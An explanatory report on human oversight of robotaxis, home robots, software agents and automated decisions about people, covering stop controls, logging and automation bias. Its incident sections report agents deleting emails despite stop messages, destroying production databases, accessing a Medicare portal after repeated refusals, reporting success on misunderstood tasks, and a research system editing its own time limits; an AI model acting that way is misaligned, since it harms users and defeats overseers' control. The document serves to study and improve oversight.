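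The change also applied only to power cuts. On 4 July 2026, in heavy traffic and crowds, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in a parking area at the city's fireworks show, and others blocked nearby streets. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked the state for standards covering extraordinary as well as ordinary conditions. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University had called for regulation of remote assistance after the power cut. A rule that only set a maximum number of cars per helper would have done little on either day, because the right number can fall from 41 to 5 within an hour. The rule would also need to make companies show what their fleets do when help doesn't come.

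### Robots at home with a remote operator

Home robots can depend much more heavily on remote workers, as 1X's humanoid NEO did in its October 2025 test. 1X planned for NEO to do simple tasks by itself and for a remote operator to take over chores it had not learned, which would also produce training data.

The formula gives a fan-out of 1 for a robot that someone controls all the time. If the robot could fold laundry alone for ten minutes and then needed five minutes of remote control, one operator could serve three homes. At a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, the operator's labor for an hour of chores a day would cost about $600 a month with constant control and $200 when shared among three homes. A company that charges a fixed price therefore has a strong reason to make operators intervene less, whether or not the robot is ready to work with less help.

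The remote operator of a home robot sees much more of a person's life than a robotaxi helper does. The cameras that show the operator a dirty plate also show post on the table, medicine on a shelf and whoever walks past. 1X said that owners would decide when an operator could connect, and could mark areas as off limits and have people blurred in the picture. These limits are sensible, but visitors and children can't set them and may not be able to tell whether software or a stranger is moving the robot.

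Control over the robot is also split between people. The owner chooses the chore, the operator moves the arms, and the company decides what the operator may do and see. The operator understands the robot but doesn't know, for example, that a chipped bowl belonged to the owner's grandmother, and the owner may have no way to tell them once the chore has started. Even with a person at the controls, the robot can therefore fail to track the reasons that matter to the household, as meaningful human control requires.

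Stopping is usually safer for a home robot than for a car, because a robot that freezes while folding towels blocks nobody. But if it loses its connection while carrying a hot pan or standing on the stairs, it must be able to put the pan down or keep its balance without help.

### One person and many software agents

An engineer who runs several coding agents at once has a job similar to a robotaxi helper's. If each agent works alone for an hour and its results take ten minutes to check, the formula gives a maximum of seven agents (60/10 + 1).

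Better agents may not raise that number by much. An agent that works for two hours instead of one usually produces about twice as much to check, so NT and IT both double and the fan-out stays at seven. Robotaxis are different because nobody has to inspect the extra miles when a car drives twice as far without help. One person can supervise more agents only if each hour of agent work takes less time to check, either because the work is easier to verify or because the supervisor has good reason to check less of it.

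The formula also works only if a system in trouble stops and asks for help. A robotaxi that can't proceed stops in plain view, but an agent that has misunderstood its task often finishes and reports success, as the one that accepted store credit for the coat did. Giving a supervisor too many agents therefore doesn't create a visible queue. If the engineer goes from seven agents to fourteen, she can keep up by spending about five minutes on each check instead of ten. The work still gets done on time, and her records don't show that she is overloaded.

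People already take shortcuts of this kind. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the developers they interviewed oversaw agents in four ways: they set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, monitored it as it worked and reviewed the results. Reviewing code that an agent had written was hard, so some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Tests are a reasonable way to save time, but they only catch mistakes that somebody thought to test for, and an agent may have written the tests too.

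Agents can all run into problems at once, like robotaxis in a power cut. If seven agents use the same model and the same instructions, they may all misread an ambiguous rule in the same way. Comparing their results won't reveal the mistake, because the results will agree. If a website that they all depend on changes, all seven may need help in the same ten minutes.

Bainbridge's argument that unused skills deteriorate also applies to software engineers. An engineer who has spent a year only reviewing code will probably find it harder to repair a broken system by hand. Bainbridge suggested that operators regularly run the process themselves. Software teams could easily do this by keeping some tasks for people, but those tasks would take up time that the agents were supposed to save.

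### What to measure

Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. Evaluators can test whether supervision works by measuring how many problems supervisors detect, how quickly they respond, how busy they are and how well the system recovers.

Detection is the hardest to measure, because nobody can count the problems that everyone missed. Planted errors, called canaries, give a rough estimate. If reviewers find 12 of 20 canaries, they probably miss a good share of the real mistakes too. Bainbridge warns against making equipment fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The canaries should therefore go into copies of the work that nobody will use.

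Average response times can be badly misleading. If 95 out of 100 requests from cars are answered in ten seconds and the other five wait half an hour, the median is ten seconds and the average is under two minutes. A city that saw only these figures would not know that an ambulance could be stuck behind one of those five cars. A company should report its longest waits, with separate figures for its busiest hours.

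Workload is the share of a supervisor's time spent on interventions. A supervisor who is busy 95% of the time on an ordinary day has almost no capacity left for an emergency. For people who review agents' work, time per check is more informative than workload because it falls when they have too much to do.

Recovery covers how a problem ended, how long that took and who had to do the work. Waymo's long stops ended with the car driving on in 96% of cases, but that figure doesn't distinguish a two-minute blockage of a junction from a forty-minute one. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to tell the city how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

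A company can collect all four numbers before an emergency by running a drill. It could simulate requests from ten times as many cars as usual during a normal shift or, in a test environment, break a service that all its agents depend on. It could then see how long the queue gets and which problems nobody notices.

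## Stopping a system and undoing its actions

A supervisor who notices a problem still needs a way to stop the system. A "stop" control can mean four things, and a product may offer one without the others. In the refund case, suppose the customer sees on her phone that her agent is discussing store credit with the shop.

| Control | What it does | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the current step | Holds the agent before its next action | The task, which can resume, and all the agent's access |
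| Cancel the task | Ends the work on this refund | Letters already sent, and access to her email for other tasks |
| Withdraw access | Cuts the agent off from her email account | Everything it has already done, and any copies it has made |
| Reverse what it did | Reopens the claim | Nothing, if the shop agrees |

### What the user of a background agent has

According to *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, part of the public manual for the agent OpenClaw, a user can cancel a task from a chat app by sending one of a fixed list of phrases, such as "stop" or "please stop", as a message on its own. By default, any other message sent while the agent is working only guides it, and only takes effect at the model's next turn. Sending "stop deleting my emails" would therefore apparently not cancel the task.

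The closest thing to a pause is a message asking the agent to wait, which works only if the model complies. Stopping programs that the agent has started in the background takes a separate command. The manual's instructions are to ask the agent to run that command, which is little help if the agent itself is causing the problem. According to All Things How, the chat command "/stop" ends only the current session, and a different command, typed on the computer, shuts down the underlying program.

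Someone who uses a hosted agent such as Meta's Muse has no computer of her own to switch off, and closing the app doesn't stop the agent's work. She can cancel the task from her phone, but only if she knows the right words. To withdraw the agent's access, she generally has to go to her email provider or bank. Undoing its actions also depends on other companies, such as an email provider that keeps a trash folder or a shop that accepts returns.

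If an agent does damage at a steady rate, the total is

damage = rate × (time to notice + time for the stop to take effect)

A stop button can shorten only the second of these times.

### An inbox that kept emptying

Summer Yue, who directs alignment work (making AI do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence lab, noticed her agent's mistake almost at once. In February 2026, she asked the agent, OpenClaw, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the conversation, and she believes this removed her instruction.

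Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept running commands to trash everything old. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on and ended its processes.

According to OpenClaw's release notes (2026), a test version numbered 24 February added "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that" to the phrases that cancel a task. This suggests that the earlier software treated her messages as ordinary conversation. The manual now lists all three.

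The agent had deleted or archived hundreds of emails. Its commands moved messages to Gmail's trash, which normally keeps them for 30 days, so Yue could probably recover most of them. The cause is less certain. Yue had removed instructions telling the agent to "be proactive" and thought she might have missed one, and CoClaw points out that no public source establishes where her own instruction was lost. The agent apologised and saved a rule to get approval in future, but that rule is another instruction it might not follow.

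### A cancelled task that left a mess

Three days later, Alexey Grigorev lost the database behind his online courses, even though he had already stopped his agent once that evening. He describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He had asked Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a "state file" listing what already exists, but his was still on his old computer, so Terraform started to build everything again. Grigorev saw a suspiciously long list of new items and cancelled the job.

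The cancellation worked, but some duplicates already existed, so he told the agent to find and delete them. Meanwhile he copied the old state file across. He didn't notice the agent unpack it and replace the current one. The agent then proposed to clean up with a single command that destroys whatever Terraform has built. That sounded logical to him, so he let it run. But the old file listed his live course platform, so the command destroyed the platform too. He found out when he checked the site and it was down.

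The deletion happened at about 11 p.m. and removed two and a half years of students' work, along with all the automatic backups he could see. Around midnight he paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS found a backup that didn't appear in his console and restored the data, including a table with 1,943,200 rows, 24 hours after the deletion.

He could have stopped the second command, but he didn't know which file it would use. He blames himself for the incident, with some justification, because the agent had advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform and he had overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

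### Three kinds of action

People can undo some actions completely, make up for others, and do neither for the rest.

- **Restorable:** someone can put things back as they were, as with a deleted file that has a backup.
- **Compensable:** money or a replacement can make good the loss, as with a refundable purchase. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe an agent that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, gave away a PlayStation 5 and lost over $1,000. Nobody had to recover the console to repair the damage.
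- **Irreversible:** nobody can restore the earlier situation, as when someone has read a message or seen private data. Money may soften the harm, but the person still knows what they read.

Whether deleted data can be restored can depend on how the agent deletes it. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent called Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. It tried to fix a problem with login credentials by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. Crane, the founder, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that this took nine seconds. That was too little time for anyone to read a warning and press stop.

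A person who deleted the volume through the dashboard of Railway, the hosting company, would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent instead used Railway's interface for other programs, which deleted the volume immediately, and Crane lost his backups as well. The company has since extended the 48-hour delay to that interface and also delays the deletion of backups, as Railway's Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

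At first, the newest backup Crane could use was three months old. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. But on Saturday, the morning after the deletion, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payments, calendars and emails. Recovering the database couldn't undo that day's disruption, so at least part of the harm could only be compensated for.

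Grigorev and Crane both lost their backups along with the original data, and both needed their providers to recover the data. A backup can protect against a broken disk, but it doesn't protect against an agent whose login has permission to delete it.

### Confirmation after the fact

If an agent sends a medical letter to the user's employer and then asks her whether that was all right, she can say no, but the employer may already have read it. A request for confirmation after an irreversible action only notifies the user. She can still use the notice to limit the damage, for example by asking the employer to delete the letter.

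A delay before an agent acts gives the user a chance to stop it. If the agent holds a letter for an hour before sending it and tells her so, she can cancel it, provided she sees the message in time. Someone who checks her phone every three hours has only a one-in-three chance of doing so. Longer delays can fail in the same way. A deletion scheduled at 6 p.m. on Friday with a 48-hour delay becomes final at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before staff who are off for the weekend have seen the notice.

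### Unauthorised actions that took months to notice

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The date comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's statement and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
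|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers it while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency notifies the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |

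OpenAI took about two months to notice its agent's access to the portal and almost another month to tell Australia, 84 days in all. The company says it wanted to finish investigating first and should have shared preliminary findings sooner. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Australia is investigating why the government's systems also failed to detect the access. The portal held aggregated figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

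In a July incident, the victim went public before the developer identified its own system as the source. According to MyJoyOnline, the AI company Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI had broken into its systems, and OpenAI said nearly a week later that its own AI was responsible.

OpenAI found both incidents in its own research and testing, so they don't show how often agents sold to the public do such things. But they show that a leading developer can take weeks to notice that an agent it is running has gone where it shouldn't.

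### Records that someone can use

To reconstruct what an agent did, an investigator needs a time-stamped record of each action, including the account the agent used and what it changed. The record should also include the instructions the model had at the time, what it had just read, and who had approved what. For changes that someone may want to undo, the record should include the earlier state. In Yue's case, the missing evidence is a copy of what remained in the model's context after compression. The agent shouldn't be able to edit or delete the record.

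Current agents often fall short of this. Passi and Singh find that the relevant information is scattered across plans, tool calls, memory and other records. Asking the agent to explain its actions afterwards is a poor substitute because, as they note, such explanations are often wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Crane published a "confession" in which his agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed. The model produced this persuasive text after the event, in answer to his question. Railway's record of the deletion request is much better evidence of what happened.

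A complete log helps control an agent while it is working only if a person or program reads the log and can act on it. OpenAI evidently had enough records to find the Medicare access in August, but by then it was too late to interrupt the agent. Albanese, the prime minister, said the portal had repeatedly refused access before the agent found a way around. An alert triggered by repeated refusals might have brought in a person on the first day.

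A simple rule could likewise halt a personal agent after 20 deletions in a minute and ask the user whether to go on. It would sometimes interrupt a legitimate clean-up, but that is a minor inconvenience. The rule has to run where the agent can't change it. Passi and Singh report that when a system Sakana AI had built to automate research exceeded its testers' time limits, it tried to edit the code to extend them.

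### Withdrawing a whole service

Sometimes a developer has to stop every copy of a system at once, usually after a faulty update. In the best-known case, which involved ordinary security software, CrowdStrike released an update on 19 July 2024 that crashed Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which prevented further crashes but didn't fix the computers already affected. Microsoft estimated that there were 8.5 million of them. Many couldn't start up properly to receive a correction, so people had to repair them by hand.

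Restoring an earlier version of an agent would not undo what the agent had already done. Suppose an update leads a personal agent to accept store credit in 10,000 refund claims before its developer restores the previous version. Later customers would be protected, but those 10,000 claims would still be settled in credit. The developer would need records good enough to identify the affected customers, and would then have to tell them in time to object.

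Stopping a service also harms people who depend on it. Crane says some of PocketOS's customers can't operate without its software. If a developer switches off a personal agent on the last day of the month, someone who relies on it to pay her rent may miss the payment without realising. Restoring the previous version avoids this if that version was safe. Otherwise the developer could let the agent read and draft but not send or pay, and give each user a list of unfinished tasks with their deadlines. Users should keep their own list of anything that can't wait, because a stopped agent can't remind them.

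The EU's AI Act will require a way to stop high-risk systems, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that lawmakers have delayed the rules for these systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

### A drill for stopping and recovering

Grigorev now tests his backups every night. AWS makes a backup at 2 a.m., and about an hour later a program builds a new database from it and checks that it can read the data. The latest copy stays available as a spare. This is a good routine, but a readable database can still be incomplete, so the check should also compare the number of records and the date of the newest one. A company also has to decide how much recent work it is willing to lose. If the backup runs at 2 a.m. and a deletion happens at 11 p.m., 21 hours of work are at risk.

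A household can run a simpler drill on a copy of its mailbox. The copy should be as large as the real one, because testing on a small inbox gave Yue false confidence. The person running the drill should use only a phone, in a different room from any computer the agent runs on. The time limits below are suggestions, and anyone whose agent handles large payments would want shorter ones.

| Step | The agent passes if |
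|---|---|
| Ask it to label 2,000 copied emails, then tell it to stop in ordinary words | Nothing changes more than 10 seconds after the message |
| Wait until after its next scheduled start | It doesn't resume the task |
| Withdraw its access in the email provider's settings, then ask it to open an email | It can't |
| Try to delete a spare backup with the agent's login | The attempt fails |
| Restore the mailbox | All 2,000 emails match the original within an hour |
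| Give the log to someone who wasn't watching | They can work out what the agent changed and when it stopped, without asking it |

If only a particular phrase stops the agent, everyone who uses the agent needs to know that phrase, and the first step counts as a failure until they do. An agent that keeps working after a stop message, or after losing its access, shouldn't be connected to the real mailbox. If only the restore fails, the agent can still read mail and make suggestions, but a person should do the deleting. Users should repeat the drill after every major update, since an update can change which messages stop the agent, as OpenClaw's did in February.

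## Reviewing automated decisions about people

The customer with the coat chose her agent and could switch it off. Someone who applies for a job, a loan or a benefit usually can't do either. An employer, bank or public agency picks the system, and they may not know it exists. The applicant's main protection is a reviewer, a person at the organisation who looks at the system's output and can overrule it.

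### How a score can settle a case

In a hypothetical example, a council's software compares housing benefit claims with other records and gives each claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. One claimant scores 87 because her name appears at two addresses. She spends three nights a week at her mother's flat as a carer. The official who opens the file sees the score in red, the summary "possible undeclared second home", and a preselected button to suspend payment. Nothing on the screen mentions her mother. The official formally makes the decision, but he sees only the facts the software shows him and would have to argue against the option it preselected.

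Tony Bader, an executive at a technology company, describes this problem in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026). He wants organisations to record what a system ranked, filtered, summarised or set as the default, and who approved the result. His article is an opinion piece with no original data, but for ranked lists, simple arithmetic supports him.

Suppose 200 people apply for a job, the software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 20 applications and interviews five people. She has no influence over the other 180, even though rejecting 15 of the 20 makes her judgement look independent. If the software ranks people with career breaks too low, she can't notice, because she never sees their applications. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, makes the same point about officials, whose oversight depends partly on which outputs reach them. The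 recruiter could check for such errors by also reading a random 20 of the other 180 applications.

### What reviewers do with bad advice

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful", though none of these defines the word precisely. Green compared the policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people can't reliably do what any of them requires.

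Some of Green's evidence comes from tools in real use. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from an algorithm's advice, but frequently to detain people it had recommended releasing. But Green also reports that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors. So reviewers can help, but an agency can't assume that its own reviewers do. Green worries more that weak oversight does harm, because it reassures an agency that a faulty tool is safe and gives it a junior official to blame.

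In a later experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. They were clearly not approving everything by reflex, but their disagreements did not filter out the discrimination. Interviews with some participants suggested this was partly because they put their company's interests before fairness.

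Researchers at the University of Washington asked people to choose three of five job candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased AI suggestions. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that people's choices followed the racial bias in the suggestions, although the qualified candidates had equal credentials.

### Trials with doctors

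Doctors have more training than most reviewers, and researchers can check their answers against a known diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

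Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The effect of a wrong recommendation was probably larger, because the loss averaged about 28 points per altered case if it all came from those three cases, and because, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest.

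A common proposal is to show reviewers the evidence behind each recommendation. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 doctors working in dermatology. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 of their own mistakes and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

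The sources helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong. When the doctor was initially right and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 cases where one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the supporting sources at random. Still, a convincing citation may make reviewers more likely to accept an AI's mistake.

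Warnings are more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 doctors, half of whom saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. But the ratings came from three other AI models, so they would not warn of a mistake that all the models shared.

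Half of the cases in both this trial and the one in Pakistan contained planted errors, probably far more than a product in use would make. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a study in ordinary care, is more reassuring. It compared the clinical notes of doctors who did and didn't receive a chatbot's help and found no detectable difference, so the doctors weren't simply copying it. The comparison can't show how they would have responded to a wrong recommendation.

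Some results raise the opposite doubt, whether a reviewer adds anything. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials in which doctors working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. But in trials like these, the doctor and the AI get the same facts from a written case. In practice, a reviewer can find out things the file leaves out. The council official could phone the claimant and learn about her mother in two minutes. If he only rereads the record the score was based on, he gives up his main advantage over the software.

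### How many cases one person can examine

Suppose the council receives 2,000 claims a day and has five reviewers, each with six hours for reviewing. Together they have 1,800 minutes a day, or 54 seconds per claim if they look at every one. The table shows how many claims they could examine if they spent longer on each.

| Time per claim | Claims reviewed a day | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
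| 54 seconds | 2,000 | 100% |
| 5 minutes | 360 | 18% |
| 8 minutes 39 seconds | 208 | 10% |
| 12 minutes 30 seconds | 144 | 7% |

The third row shows the average time doctors with an AI model spent on each written case in a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Doctors without the model took 46 seconds longer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The last row shows the time allowed per case in the Pakistani trial. A benefit claim may be simpler than a diagnosis, but at the speed in the third row, the council would need 48 reviewers to examine every claim properly.

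*LAAF* (2026) distinguishes ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which someone questions the evidence. It finds repeated warnings in the literature that overloaded reviewers slide from substantive to ceremonial review. Time pressure can also make individual mistakes worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice led medical experts to abandon a correct judgement about a tissue sample in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. That share was the same under time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth.

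With the same five people, the council would do better to review fewer claims. If the software recommends suspending 200 of the 2,000, spending 8 minutes 39 seconds on each takes nearly 29 of the 30 hours available. In the remaining time, the reviewers could check about eight claims chosen at random from the other 1,800. Over a few months, these checks would show whether the software also makes mistakes that nobody complains about.

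The best-known example of the alternative is the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program picked out claims where the treatment didn't match a list of accepted diagnoses, and doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, compared with about 43,000 hours at the speed of the doctors in the 2024 trial, or two months of full-time work for roughly 125 doctors.

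Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the program used simple sorting, not AI, and sped up payment for routine, inexpensive tests. It also said the program denied nobody care, because the patients had already been treated. This reply is partly fair, since comparing a code with a list takes hardly any time. But then the doctor's signature adds nothing to the comparison, and patients still get the bill for tests they have had. Members of Congress asked Cigna for records, and patients sued. In 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the lawsuit to continue. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician, not software, to make any health insurer's decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

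### When the law counts a person as involved

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when people have given explicit consent, but even then they can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

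The word "solely" creates a loophole. As Green points out, an organisation could read it to mean that any human involvement is enough to avoid the rule, which would give it a reason to add a person who approves everything. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidance that requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

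The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan to applicants with a poor score.

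Under the ruling, the invented council's score could also count as the decision if officials suspend nearly everyone who scores above 80, even if an official formally makes each suspension. The ruling might also lead an organisation to want its staff to disagree with the software now and then just to show that they can, which would satisfy a lawyer but not help claimants.

Britain replaced Article 22 with new rules in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which took effect for automated decisions on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the result. This definition is better than the old one and fits earlier guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, which Green quotes, that a decision doesn't escape the rules just because someone has "rubber-stamped"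 it.

But the Act also permits more automation. The general restriction now applies only to significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An organisation may fully automate other significant decisions if it tells people about the decision, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention when they ask for it. Claimants therefore now have to know that they can ask for human intervention, and request it themselves.

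California's privacy regulations contain the most specific test of human involvement. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the system's output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions, including hiring and dismissal, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. California's lawmakers have also pursued a ban on dismissals decided by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one version in October 2025 as too broad, and the proposal returned in 2026, so employers should check the text in force. A ban on decisions made by AI "alone" has the same weakness as one that uses "solely". Unless it also defines the manager's role, an employer could comply by having her click "confirm" on a list of names.

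None of these tests sets a minimum time for a review. A court could still consider time as evidence, because nobody can weigh other relevant information in 1.2 seconds. (The EU's AI Act adds separate duties of human oversight for high-risk systems.)

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions. A doctor has been required every time so far, although Fortune (2026) reported the launch with the words "no doctor required". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise each request in the first of three phases, and Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that this requirement still applied in October.

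In a Utah trial of AI prescription renewals, a patient proves who she is and chooses a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed. The AI checks the earlier prescription and asks about side effects and changes in her health. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or holds the request because it needs more information, such as a laboratory test. It can't start a treatment or change a dose. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the trial covers 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. At launch, the plan was for doctors to check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine before the AI handled that class alone.

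Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Origo adds that when the AI did not recommend renewal, doctors thought it was right in 69% of cases and too cautious in 31%.

Out of every 1,000 requests, then, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals, and the doctors would disagree with about 65 of them. Working alone, it would have sent those 65 prescriptions to a pharmacy. It would also hold back renewals for about 87 patients who the doctors thought could safely have had their medicine. Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, reports that agreement rose to 97% after a second review, which would reduce the 65 to about 22. Doctronic rated the disagreements it reported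 in the early months as posing between no risk and minor-to-moderate risk. About three months after launch, the state had received no reports of serious incidents.

These results come from a small sample and from Doctronic's own doctors. If the doctors saw the AI's recommendation before forming a view, automation bias may explain part of their agreement with it. The state has started an independent review. It also commissioned or received an outside test in which people tried to trick the system. The test found possible vulnerabilities, but officials concluded that the safeguards greatly limit the danger to ordinary users.

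Even 250 checks for each class of medicine would be too few to detect rare harm. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among the 250, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, by the same rule of thumb used for an agent's purchases. In a class with 10,000 renewals a year, that rate would mean about 120 dangerous renewals.

Yesil argues that agreement shows whether the system followed a protocol, not whether patients stayed well. For example, Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, says in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then has to determine whether the medicine is causing it. The AI does ask about side effects, but a patient who doesn't connect the rash with her tablets may answer no, and a reviewing doctor who reads only her answers would miss it too.

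Members of Utah's medical licensing board complained that the state had not consulted them, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The state has since signed agreements with two large health systems and plans to use outside evaluators. One argument for automating renewals is that some patients go without medicine because they can't get an appointment. A trial that counts only bad renewals would miss that harm. The state admits it doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

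Doctors may not keep reviewing renewals, because the fee covers so little of their time. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch, which covers two minutes of a doctor's time at $120 an hour. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes one of Utah's newer trials, run by August AI, in which doctors will at first review refills before patients receive them and later only afterwards. A doctor who finds a mistake a week after the patient receives a refill can stop the remaining tablets, but the patient will already have taken seven days' worth.

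Utah's patients can at least choose between the AI and a doctor, but the benefit claimant cannot apply to another council.

### Why the override rate proves little

Organisations often cite their override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, as evidence of oversight. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) instead separates four outcomes: the reviewer corrects a mistake, accepts a mistake, changes a correct output, or passes an unclear case to someone else. The table applies the first three to invented offices that each handle 1,000 cases.

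| | System's mistakes | Corrected | Accepted | Right outputs changed | Override rate | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Office B | 200 | 20 | 180 | 0 | 2% | 180 |
| Office C | 20 | 5 | 15 | 145 | 15% | 160 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, but A's reviewers are perfect and B's miss nine in ten mistakes. Office C overrides far more often than A and does much worse, like the judges who went against an algorithm's advice in order to detain people.

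Reviewers who agree with an AI's mistake are not necessarily trusting it blindly, because they might have been wrong without it. In the trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), an AI model showed pathologists a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations, and their final diagnosis matched it in 93 of the 120. In 81 of those 93 cases, the pathologist's diagnosis without AI was also wrong, so the AI had turned a right answer into a wrong one only 12 times.

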